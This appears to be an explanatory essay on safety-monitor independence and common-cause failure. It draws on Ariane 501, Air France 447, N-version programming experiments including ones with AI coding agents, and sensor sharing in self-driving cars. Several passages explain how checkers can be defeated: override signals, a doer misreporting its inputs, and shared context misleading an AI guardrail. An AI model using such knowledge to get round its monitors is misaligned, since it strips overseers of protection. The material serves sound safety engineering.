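# Can a safety monitor be independent if it shares the system's inputs and concepts?

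## What a safety monitor does and what independence can mean

A safety monitor is a component that checks another system while it runs and can block, replace or stop that system's actions. Engineers fit monitors to aircraft flight controllers, industrial robots and the software that drives self-driving cars. AI developers put them around AI agents and language models, where they are usually called guardrails. They all add monitors because the monitored system will sometimes fail, and something else should catch the failure before it does harm.

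That only works if the monitor still functions when the monitored system fails. If both fail on the same occasion (a coincident failure), the monitor gives no protection. Designers usually respond to this worry by calling the monitor "independent", but the word has at least three meanings in engineering, and a design can be independent in one of these senses and still have both components fail together.

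### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's attitude and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units ran in parallel with the same hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby, so that the on-board computer could switch to it if the active unit failed.

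Each unit ran a routine that aligned its sensor platform before launch. The routine had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement carried over with the software from the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so one value in the routine exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit integer the software tried to convert it to. The conversion raised an error, and the specification required a unit with an error to report a failure and shut down its processor. The stand-by unit shut down first. The active unit shut down for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, so the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

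The software had switched off what the Board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults. If a fault strikes one unit at random, it is sensible to shut that unit down and use the spare. But a design error is present in both units, and the same flight triggers it in both. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement on the inquiry, listed among its remedies a review of how the rocket manages double failures.

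This is a common-cause failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for the safety of car electronics, defines the term as a failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. If the elements also fail in the same way, the standard calls it a common mode failure. One of its examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors and goes to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault.

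### How a monitor works

Ariane's second unit was a spare, and a spare does the same job as the original. A monitor does a different and usually much simpler job. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the arrangement for aircraft and other machines:

1. The monitored system proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a thrust.
2. The monitor reads the proposal, together with some information about the current situation, such as position and speed.
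3. It compares these with a safety condition.
4. If the condition holds, the action goes through unchanged. If it does not, the monitor blocks the action or puts a safe one in its place.

The monitored system can be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

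The safety condition has to test whether a safe way out still exists, because harm can become unavoidable before it occurs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. A car at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v with maximum braking deceleration a, can stop in time if v² ≤ 2ad. The monitor lets the driver or the software do anything within that limit, and brakes when the car reaches it.

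The formula doesn't refer to how the driving software works. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a main attraction of the approach, because the guarantee holds for any primary controller and engineers can change the controller without verifying the monitor again. This is a real kind of independence, but the monitor still has to get d and v from somewhere. If it gets d from the same faulty measurement as the driving software, it will evaluate the formula correctly with a wrong number and let the car hit the wall. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that traditional monitors often assume such estimates are reliable.

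Safety monitors often follow one of two standard patterns. In the doer/checker pattern, a complex "doer" performs the task and a simpler "checker" can veto it. This is economically appealing because only the checker needs the slow, expensive development process for safety-critical parts. The Simplex pattern adds a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the complex one runs into problems.

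Sha explains Simplex in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. Then they check whether the result is in order, which is easy. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. The check is harder in a physical system, where there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes rejecting a command only if it would take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. The Boeing 777 has two controllers of this kind, an elaborate new one and a secondary one with control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25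 years.

The sorting example is simpler than almost any case in practice, because the checker can read the whole list directly instead of through a sensor such as a camera.

### Coverage and false alarms

Coverage is the share of the monitored system's dangerous failures that the monitor catches in time. A false alarm is an intervention when there was no danger. Either is easy to get right if the other doesn't matter, since a monitor can reach full coverage by always intervening and avoid false alarms by never intervening.

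Ferreira and colleagues list the usual measures for monitors of machine-learning perception. Recall is the proportion of invalid inputs that the monitor rejects, and the false positive rate is the proportion of valid inputs that it rejects. A monitor can have high recall on a benchmark and still have poor coverage on the road. Recall counts all errors equally, though in a car, mistaking a tree for a street lamp may change nothing, while missing a pedestrian may kill someone. Recall also doesn't measure whether the alarm came early enough to brake.

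False alarms can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that simply stopping is risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

Coverage is a share of the monitored system's failures, not of all hazards, and most of the difficulty with independence comes from this. A monitor's overall accuracy does not measure coverage, because the monitor might catch 99 in 100 hazards in a general test but far fewer of the hazards that the monitored system gets wrong, if the same hazards are hard for both.

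### Three senses of independence

Isolation means that one part cannot corrupt or override the other. Separate development means that different people, companies or AI models built the two parts without conferring. Statistical independence means that knowing one part has failed does not change the probability that the other has failed too. In symbols, P(A|B) = P(A), where A and B are the two failures. Statistically independent parts will still sometimes fail together, but no more often than expected by chance.

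Statistical independence is the sense that bears on coverage, and people often infer it from isolation or from separate development. Neither inference works.

Ariane shows that isolation does not guarantee independence. Neither inertial unit caused the other to fail, but each shut itself down, on its own processor, because of the same oversized number. *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, by the certification company exida, explains how the 2011 edition of the car-safety standard distinguishes the two ideas. "Freedom from interference" rules out only cascading failures, in which the failure of one element causes another to fail, where these would violate a safety goal. "Independence" also rules out common-cause failures. A supplier can therefore truthfully promise freedom from interference without having checked for common-cause failures.

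A famous experiment from the 1980s tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Of these programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code.

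The students made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult, not because they copied. One task was to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

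AI coding agents behave much the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

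Separate development did help. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones. Both experiments used a single small problem and compared programs that do the same job. A monitor has a different job, so it may share fewer mistakes with the system it checks, but how many fewer has to be measured. Törngren and colleagues, who want to keep common-cause failures out of their own two-channel design for cars, say that diversity by itself guarantees neither safety nor availability.

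### A checker that the doer can override

Sometimes a monitor that is meant to be isolated from the system isn't. Safe Autonomy's *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019), an excerpt from a paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, describes a mistake that designers of autonomous vehicles make with the doer/checker pattern. A simple checker keeps a wide margin around obstacles, so it may stop the car from entering an alley only slightly wider than the car. To avoid this, the designers let the driving software send a signal that overrides the checker. A fault in the driving software can then turn off the check on that software.

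In a less obvious version, the checker steps in only when the driving software reports its own failure or when its heartbeat (a regular signal meant to show that it is running) stops. But a timer can keep the heartbeat going after much of the software has crashed or begun to produce wrong results. A self-test can at best show that the software operates as designed, and the design may be unsafe.

The override makes the doer part of the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold, even though the diagram shows a separate checker built to a high standard in both arrangements. Developers can fix this by building the doer to the same standard as the checker, which defeats the purpose of the pattern, or by removing the override and accepting a car that avoids narrow alleys.

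Koopman, Kane and Black recommend a thought experiment for finding such cases. It assumes that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to compromise safety in the worst way it can. If the doer could succeed, it is safety-relevant, even if the diagram shows otherwise. "The doer" here includes every sensor and actuator that the designers have not classed as safety-related. The experiment therefore also catches a checker that nobody can override but that gets its information about the road only from the doer's cameras and software, because the doer could defeat it by misreporting the road.

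Dependence of this quieter sort can arise by at least five routes:

- Sensors: a monitor that reads the same camera as the monitored system loses its view of the road when the system does.
- Perception models: two neural networks with similar training can misread the same scene in the same way, which puts the same error into each one's world model, the internal account of what is around the vehicle or robot.
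- Ontology, the set of categories and definitions in which a system describes the world and its dangers: if neither component has a category for some danger, neither will react to it.
- Training: if developers retrain a system until its monitor stops objecting, the failures that remain may be the ones the monitor misses.
- Context, all the text that a language model reads before it answers or acts: a document that misleads an AI agent can also mislead a guardrail that reads the same document.

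## How dependent failures change the risk calculation

Each of these routes makes the monitor more likely to fail when the monitored system fails. How much protection this removes depends on how often each component fails and how strongly their failures are correlated.

### The probability that both fail

Take a long series of occasions, such as road scenes. Let A be 1 whenever the monitored system fails and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 whenever the monitor would miss the danger. The average of A is the system's failure rate p1, and the average of B is the monitor's failure rate p2. The product A·B is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability of a coincident failure. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

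cov(A, B) = P(both fail) − p1·p2

To get the error correlation ρ, divide this covariance by the standard deviations of A and B. For quantities that are always 0 or 1, these are √(p1(1−p1)) and √(p2(1−p2)). Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The product p1·p2 is the coincidence that chance alone would produce, and the rest is the excess due to dependence.

An engineer who doesn't know ρ can still put an upper limit on the probability that both components fail. They can't fail together more often than either one fails, so the probability is at most the smaller of p1 and p2. If the monitored system fails on 10% of occasions and the monitor independently fails on 5%, both fail on 0.5% of occasions and the monitor's coverage is 95%. At worst, the monitor fails only when the system does, so both fail on 5% of occasions and coverage is 50%.

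In that worst case, ρ is about 0.69. The correlation can't reach 1 when two components have different failure rates, because the one that fails more often must sometimes fail alone. A moderate ρ may therefore already be the highest the failure rates allow.

Small correlations matter most when failures are rare. If each component fails once in 10,000 occasions and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million. With ρ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.00000001 + 0.000001, or about one in a million, which is about a hundred times as often. Nearly all of that risk comes from the correlation. Making both components ten times more reliable would cut coincident failures a hundredfold under independence, but only about tenfold if ρ stayed at 0.01.

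It is tempting to multiply the two rates anyway, because testing for very low failure rates takes so long. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, put the cost of 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at about 4,600 tests without a single failure, and of 1 in 10,000 at about 46,000. On the same arithmetic, one in a million takes 4.6 million. Two systems that each pass 4,600 tests look like a bargain by comparison. But Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn that two channels with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 do not justify a claim of one in a million, since their failures will generally be positively correlated. (They offer a different calculation for a backup so simple that it may have no faults at all.)

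### The beta factor

Researchers can measure ρ for two neural networks or two language models by running both on the same test set. Hardware engineers seldom have enough failures on record to do that, and usually rely on a cruder device called the beta factor. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a help page from a maker of reliability software, describes how it splits up a component's failure rate. A fraction β goes to common causes, such as vibration, heat or bad maintenance, and the remaining 1 − β to random failures of that component alone. If two identical components each fail with probability p, then both fail with probability of about

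βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p at 1 in 10,000 and β at 1%, the probability that both components fail is again about one in a million. If the two components have the same failure rate, the correlation formula becomes ρp + (1−ρ)p², so β and ρ are nearly equal when failures are rare.

The value of β often comes from a checklist. An assessor answers questions written by experts about the equipment's design and operation, then converts the score into a β. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, has an annex on the method. The 2000 edition includes tables for estimating β (IEC, 2000), and IEC (2010) describes the annex as covering hardware-related common cause failures.

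A software package called BETAPLUS has a similar checklist. In the first of the two scoring columns in O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, separate circuit boards earn up to 85 points, separate racks up to 90, and separate rooms or buildings up to 95. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100. The criteria in O'Reilly's *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* also include whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements without communicating.

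Nuclear risk analysts mostly use more detailed models related to the beta factor and update the parameters periodically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* describes these models. But what counts as a common-cause failure is partly a matter of convention. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the field has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis.

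A checklist score can reasonably estimate the effect of a fire or a power surge on two identical boards, but it is a poor guide to a safety monitor, because a monitor in its own rack could earn its 90 points while reading the same camera as the system it checks. Using a single β also treats every occasion alike. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, object to this kind of simplification in software. The chance that programs fail together probably varies with the input, and they doubt that one correlation coefficient can capture that.

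### Why separately built programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's alternative starts by assuming that programmers work independently, which is the most favourable assumption about development. They imagine all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that give a wrong output on x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function.

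Now pick two programs at random. On any particular input x they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, the probability is the average of θ², and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Someone who assumed independence would calculate the square of the average. The actual probability that both programs fail is higher by the variance. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the variance is zero if and only if every input that can occur is equally hard. In any real task, some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was more likely a hard one, and the other program is more likely to have failed too.

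Littlewood and colleagues give a small invented example with five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ | Contribution to one program failing | Contribution to both failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
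| Total | 100% | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A randomly chosen program is right 99.42% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0034% of occasions, but they actually do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Even though nobody copied anyone's work, a second program used as a backup would be right in only 36% of the cases where the first one fails.

The example also shows that ρ depends on which inputs are tested, which makes it hard to compare between tests. Over all five inputs, ρ is 0.64. If a tester leaves out the easy input and keeps the others in the same proportions, ρ falls to 0.14, although the programs are the same and the backup still works in 36% of failures. For a safety monitor, the share of the system's failures that the monitor misses (1 minus coverage) is therefore more informative than ρ.

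Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption and let developers build the two programs by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θA)·(average of θB) + cov(θA, θB)

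This is a better description of a monitor, which usually works in a different way from the system it checks. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. Suppose that half of all scenes are at night and half by day, and that each component fails on 1% of scenes overall:

- If both fail on 2% of night scenes and never by day, the covariance is positive. They fail together on 0.02% of scenes, twice as often as independence predicts.
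- If A fails on 2% of night scenes and never by day, while B fails on 1% of scenes at any hour, the covariance is zero. They fail together on 0.01% of scenes, exactly as independence predicts.
- If A fails only at night and B only by day, the covariance is negative and they never fail together.

A designer can get better-than-independent protection by choosing a monitor that is strong where the monitored system is weak, but there is little evidence that anyone has done so. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Finding the negative correlation took 13 programs built by one method and 29 by the other, and no real project builds that many.

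There is also a trade-off between a monitor's difference from the system and its reliability. A very different monitor that fails often may fail together with the system more often than a similar one that rarely fails. These results are averages over all the programs that developers might have written, so they can't be used to certify a particular pair. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the level of dependence has to be measured.

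### Measuring it with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson measured how often student-written programs failed on the same inputs. Exactly two programs failed on 551 inputs, three on 343, four on 242, five on 73, six on 32, seven on 12 and eight on 2. The total number of inputs with shared failures was about ten times what independence predicts, and about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

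Some pairs failed together much more often than the total suggests. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, was right on more than 99.9% of all inputs but failed on all 323 of those, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. ρ for this pair is only about 0.59, but that is the maximum possible with these two failure rates.

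Similar mistakes don't always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but made two or more fail on the same input only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* also describes the reverse, where faults in unrelated parts of different programs caused failures on the same inputs. Measuring how often two programs fail together therefore requires running both on the same inputs, not just comparing their mistakes.

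Redundancy helped a good deal in the experiment, although it is often cited as evidence against using several programs. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and groups of three that voted on the answer failed on about 40. Given the individual failure rates, the groups would have failed on about one in a million if the failures had been independent. Some groups of three were still less reliable than some single programs.

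### The dispute

The criticism came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming (running several separately written programs and voting on the result), and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them at length.

One complaint was that the UCLA group's own experiment had produced a different result. The group removed 82 faults from its six programs, each written in a different language, before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that the UCLA group had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures, and had never tested for independence. NASA later led a study, in which Kelly took part, of 20 programs developed at four universities with methods close to UCLA's. The study tested the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected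 independence.

The critics also blamed a casual development process. The programmers were students, they didn't have to follow a software development standard, and the acceptance test had only 200 cases. Knight and Leveson reply that the programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, far below the 0.27 in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they concede that Kelly may have picked harder inputs. They also doubt that more testing would have helped, because test writers are likely to overlook the same cases as the programmers. They cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

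Avizienis and Lyu considered the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment too small. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 in their own experiment at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because it left the programmers free to choose their methods. They argued that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike.

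Joseph's objection matters most for monitors. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Their reply is fair for a flight controller, which has to keep flying the aircraft. But a monitor that compares its own answer with the system's can raise the alarm when the two are wrong in different ways, which is enough if the machine can stop safely. For such a monitor, the number of coincident failures is an upper limit on the number of dangerous ones.

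Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the main point. They had claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem, and their critics had no measurement that contradicted this. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce the correlation, but when the reply appeared, nobody had run a controlled comparison to test that.

### Programs written by AI

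Language models have made this kind of experiment easier to run. Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents and calculated ρ for each pair of programs in which both failed at least once. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 such pairs written in different languages, 81 had ρ equal to 1, meaning the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Another 40 had ρ of zero or less, and only 25 fell in between, so an average would describe almost none of these pairs. A developer who picked two programs at random might get excellent protection or none.

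Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to the specification, which is unclear about how to measure an angle. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the common faults they studied came from a defect in the specification. Even a specification that people have used and corrected for decades can be a common cause of failure.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, widened the test to 224 programming problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance, which is F1·F2/T if one program fails F1 of T tests and the other fails F2. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly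 more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 71.8% did.

Voting among three programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues calculate that groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, these figures dropped to 27% and 24%.

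Much of the shared failure may occur simply because some tests are harder than others. The chance calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee showed is necessary for independence, and separating edge cases from ordinary inputs only partly corrects for differences in difficulty. But the difference between same-model and mixed groups suggests that programs from one model also share weaknesses. Asking the same model for an unconventional solution barely changed the overlap in failures. Using a different model reduced it more, especially when the models were strong. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and the most correlated pair consisted of two weak models. All twelve models are well behind the best now available, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer models.

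## When the monitor and the system read the same sensors

A shared sensor is the simplest way for one fault to reach both the monitored system and its monitor. Engineers have good reasons to share sensors. A second set costs money, takes up space and needs maintenance, and its readings will sometimes differ from the first set's when nothing is wrong, which causes false alarms.

### A frozen camera

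Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. It can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. Its monitor checks that v² ≤ 2ad, and gets the distance d from the same camera that the driving software uses.

When the lorry is 80 metres away, the program that runs the camera hangs, and the last good image keeps arriving. The driving software calculates a distance of 80 metres and keeps the car at the same speed. The monitor calculates the same distance and finds that v² is 400, well below the limit of 1,280. After 2.75 seconds the car passes the last point at which it could have stopped. After 4 seconds it hits the lorry, while both components still calculate a distance of 80 metres.

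Detecting the fault requires evidence from outside the image, such as a timestamp that has stopped advancing or a wheel sensor that shows the car moving while the view stays the same. Comparing the two components would not reveal the fault, because they agree, and nor would checking the image quality, because the image is a sharp picture of a real road.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, uses "silent failure" for this situation, where a system keeps running and acts with confidence on an invalid picture of the world. A sensor that stops sending data is less dangerous, because software can easily detect the gap and stop the car, provided someone has written that check. A LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, may send an empty set of points when it crashes, and a program without the check could treat that as an empty road.

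### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the trouble began when ice crystals blocked the aircraft's pitot tubes, which face forwards and measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers use that pressure to calculate the airspeed.

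Each of the A330's three pitot tubes supplies its own computer and has its own heating controller. Their measurements would look independent on a wiring diagram, but all three tubes flew through the same cloud. The certification tests for such tubes did not represent the icing conditions that aircraft meet at high altitude. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for up to 61.

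A blocked tube can make several instruments wrong in a consistent way. Suppose an A330 is flying at 35,000 feet and 80% of the speed of sound, into a 30-knot headwind. If ice makes the computers calculate 30% instead, the indicated airspeed drops from 272 knots to 97, the altitude reading falls by about 300 feet, and the outside temperature reading rises from −54 °C to −31 °C. These readings are consistent with each other because the computers use the same faulty pressure for all of them. The wind reading reveals the fault by changing to an absurd 249-knot tailwind, because the computers also use the aircraft's speed over the ground to calculate it, and that speed comes from a different instrument.

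The flight computers also compare the three airspeeds. They normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, they drop it and average the remaining two, and if those two diverge, they reject both. They also react if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second. These checks worked on flight 447. The computers detected the inconsistency, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not understand what had happened and raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, its wings meeting the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. But comparing the speeds helps only if the tubes fail at different times or by different amounts. If all three had iced up slowly and identically, the computers would have accepted three matching wrong speeds.

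The stall warning used separate sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, but it also depended on the airspeed readings. The angle sensors need enough airflow to work, so to prevent false alarms the software ignored them whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again. By then it was probably too late to recover, but the design was still faulty. A list of the warning's sensors would have shown that the angle sensors were separate from the pitot tubes, but not that low airspeed readings could make the software ignore them.

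### Faults that defeat different kinds of sensor

Three identical tubes are vulnerable to the same ice. Self-driving cars usually combine cameras, radar and LiDAR, which work on different physical principles. Low sun can blind a camera while the radar still measures distances correctly.

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of these three sensors by cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which combine several causes. They argue that redundancy across sensor types can fail to protect against calibration, software and synergistic faults.

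Calibration faults put a sensor's data in the wrong place. To combine data from a camera and a LiDAR, the software needs the exact position and direction of each sensor on the car, which vibration, heat or a knock can change. If a sensor points one degree away from its recorded direction, an object 100 metres away appears about 1.75 metres to one side, or roughly half a lane. The sensor still works and its data are clean, so software that gives less weight to poor-quality data would not discount them. Possenti and colleagues consider slow drift especially insidious, because the car keeps working while its sensors' data gradually fall out of alignment.

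Software faults in this scheme occur inside the sensor or its driver program, before the car combines the data. They can freeze, delay or reorder correct measurements. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit that inserts such faults into recorded driving data. To simulate a crashed sensor, it repeats the last good image for a camera and empties the frame for LiDAR or radar. It can also delay camera and LiDAR data by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds and radar data by 0.25 to 2 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres in 2 seconds. The delayed radar data shows where objects were at the start of that interval, so fusing it with a current camera image mixes two different moments in one scene.

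In a combined fault, two causes produce an effect that neither would produce alone. For example, a crack in a lens lets in moisture, and the condensation scatters light around the crack. A worn LiDAR scanner in fog produces moving blind spots that look like ordinary variation in the scene. A detector designed to recognise a worn scanner or fog may recognise neither when the two occur together.

The case is strong for calibration and software faults because it follows from how fusion works. It is weaker for combined faults because Possenti and colleagues derived the combinations by pairing single faults from their own list and do not report how often any occur on the road. They also have not calibrated their toolkit's severity levels against damaged sensors, so tests with it can show which faults a design is sensitive to, but not how often it will fail.

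### One world model or two

Most self-driving cars combine data from all their sensors into a single world model. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Intel, Weast (2020) argues that this is unsafe, because mud on the front camera or a metal plate that confuses the radar can make the whole model inaccurate. Weast proposes two separate channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and LiDAR, each good enough to drive the car alone.

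Mobileye, a maker of driving systems then owned by Intel, was building a car with two separate sensor channels. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) is a Mobileye blog post, so its safety claims are the vendor's own. It describes a camera channel as the "backbone" and a radar and LiDAR channel as the backup, each with its own world model. To check that each channel could drive without the other, Mobileye ran one fleet of test cars with cameras only and another with radar and LiDAR only. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the arrangement to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time.

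Weast's objection to fusion is partly out of date. Possenti and colleagues cite several newer fusion methods that give less weight to a degraded sensor or keep working when one fails. Fusion can also detect things that separate channels miss. For example, a pedestrian at dusk may leave a faint trace in the camera image and another in the radar data. Together these may be enough for a detection, even though each might be too weak on its own.

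A single world model is a poor basis for a monitor. If the driving software and the monitor both rely on it, neither can detect a pedestrian who is missing from it. Sensor fusion makes such an error less likely but doesn't correct it once it has happened. With a second world model, the monitor can still find a pedestrian who is missing from the first.

A system with two channels also needs a rule for when they disagree. A car can brake whenever either channel reports a danger. It then misses only the dangers that both channels miss, but it brakes for the false alarms of both. Weast thinks false alarms merely make the ride uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but notes elsewhere in the same paper that many don't. The car could instead ignore the faulty channel and drive on with the other, but a disagreement between two channels doesn't show which one is wrong. The A330's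 computers could reject a single bad airspeed because they had two others to compare it with.

If a car has only cameras, its emergency brake cannot use a different kind of sensor. Designers can add separate cameras for the brake, which helps against a cracked lens but not against low sun. Some monitors also share the driving system's internal signals. *EvoEye* (2026) describes one that uses signals from inside the system's modules to predict failures. Such a monitor can detect early signs of trouble in the planning software, but if a frozen image leaves every module behaving normally, it has little evidence of the failure.

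### From p to p²

Two channels appeal to Weast and Mobileye mainly because they seem to make safety easy to prove. Weast starts from a human driver who causes an injury about once in 50,000 hours. A car that failed once in a million hours would be 20 times better, but a fleet of a million such cars would still have an accident every hour. Weast therefore aims for one failure in 10 million hours, which is too rare to prove by test driving. If the channels are independent and each fails with probability p, both fail with probability p². Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would then fail together once in 100 million hours. Weast expects a fleet of 100 cars to prove the rate for one channel in a few months.

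Weast says the result would be 10,000 times safer than a human driver, although by the paper's own figure for humans it would be 2,000 times safer. More seriously, each channel alone would be five times worse than a human, so the safety claim depends entirely on the channels being independent, which Weast assumes.

At these failure rates, as in the earlier example, an error correlation of just 0.01 raises joint failures to about one in a million hours, the rate Weast thinks society might not accept. Reducing them to one in 10 million hours requires a correlation below about 0.0009, which means that the other channel can fail in no more than one in 1,000 of the camera channel's failures.

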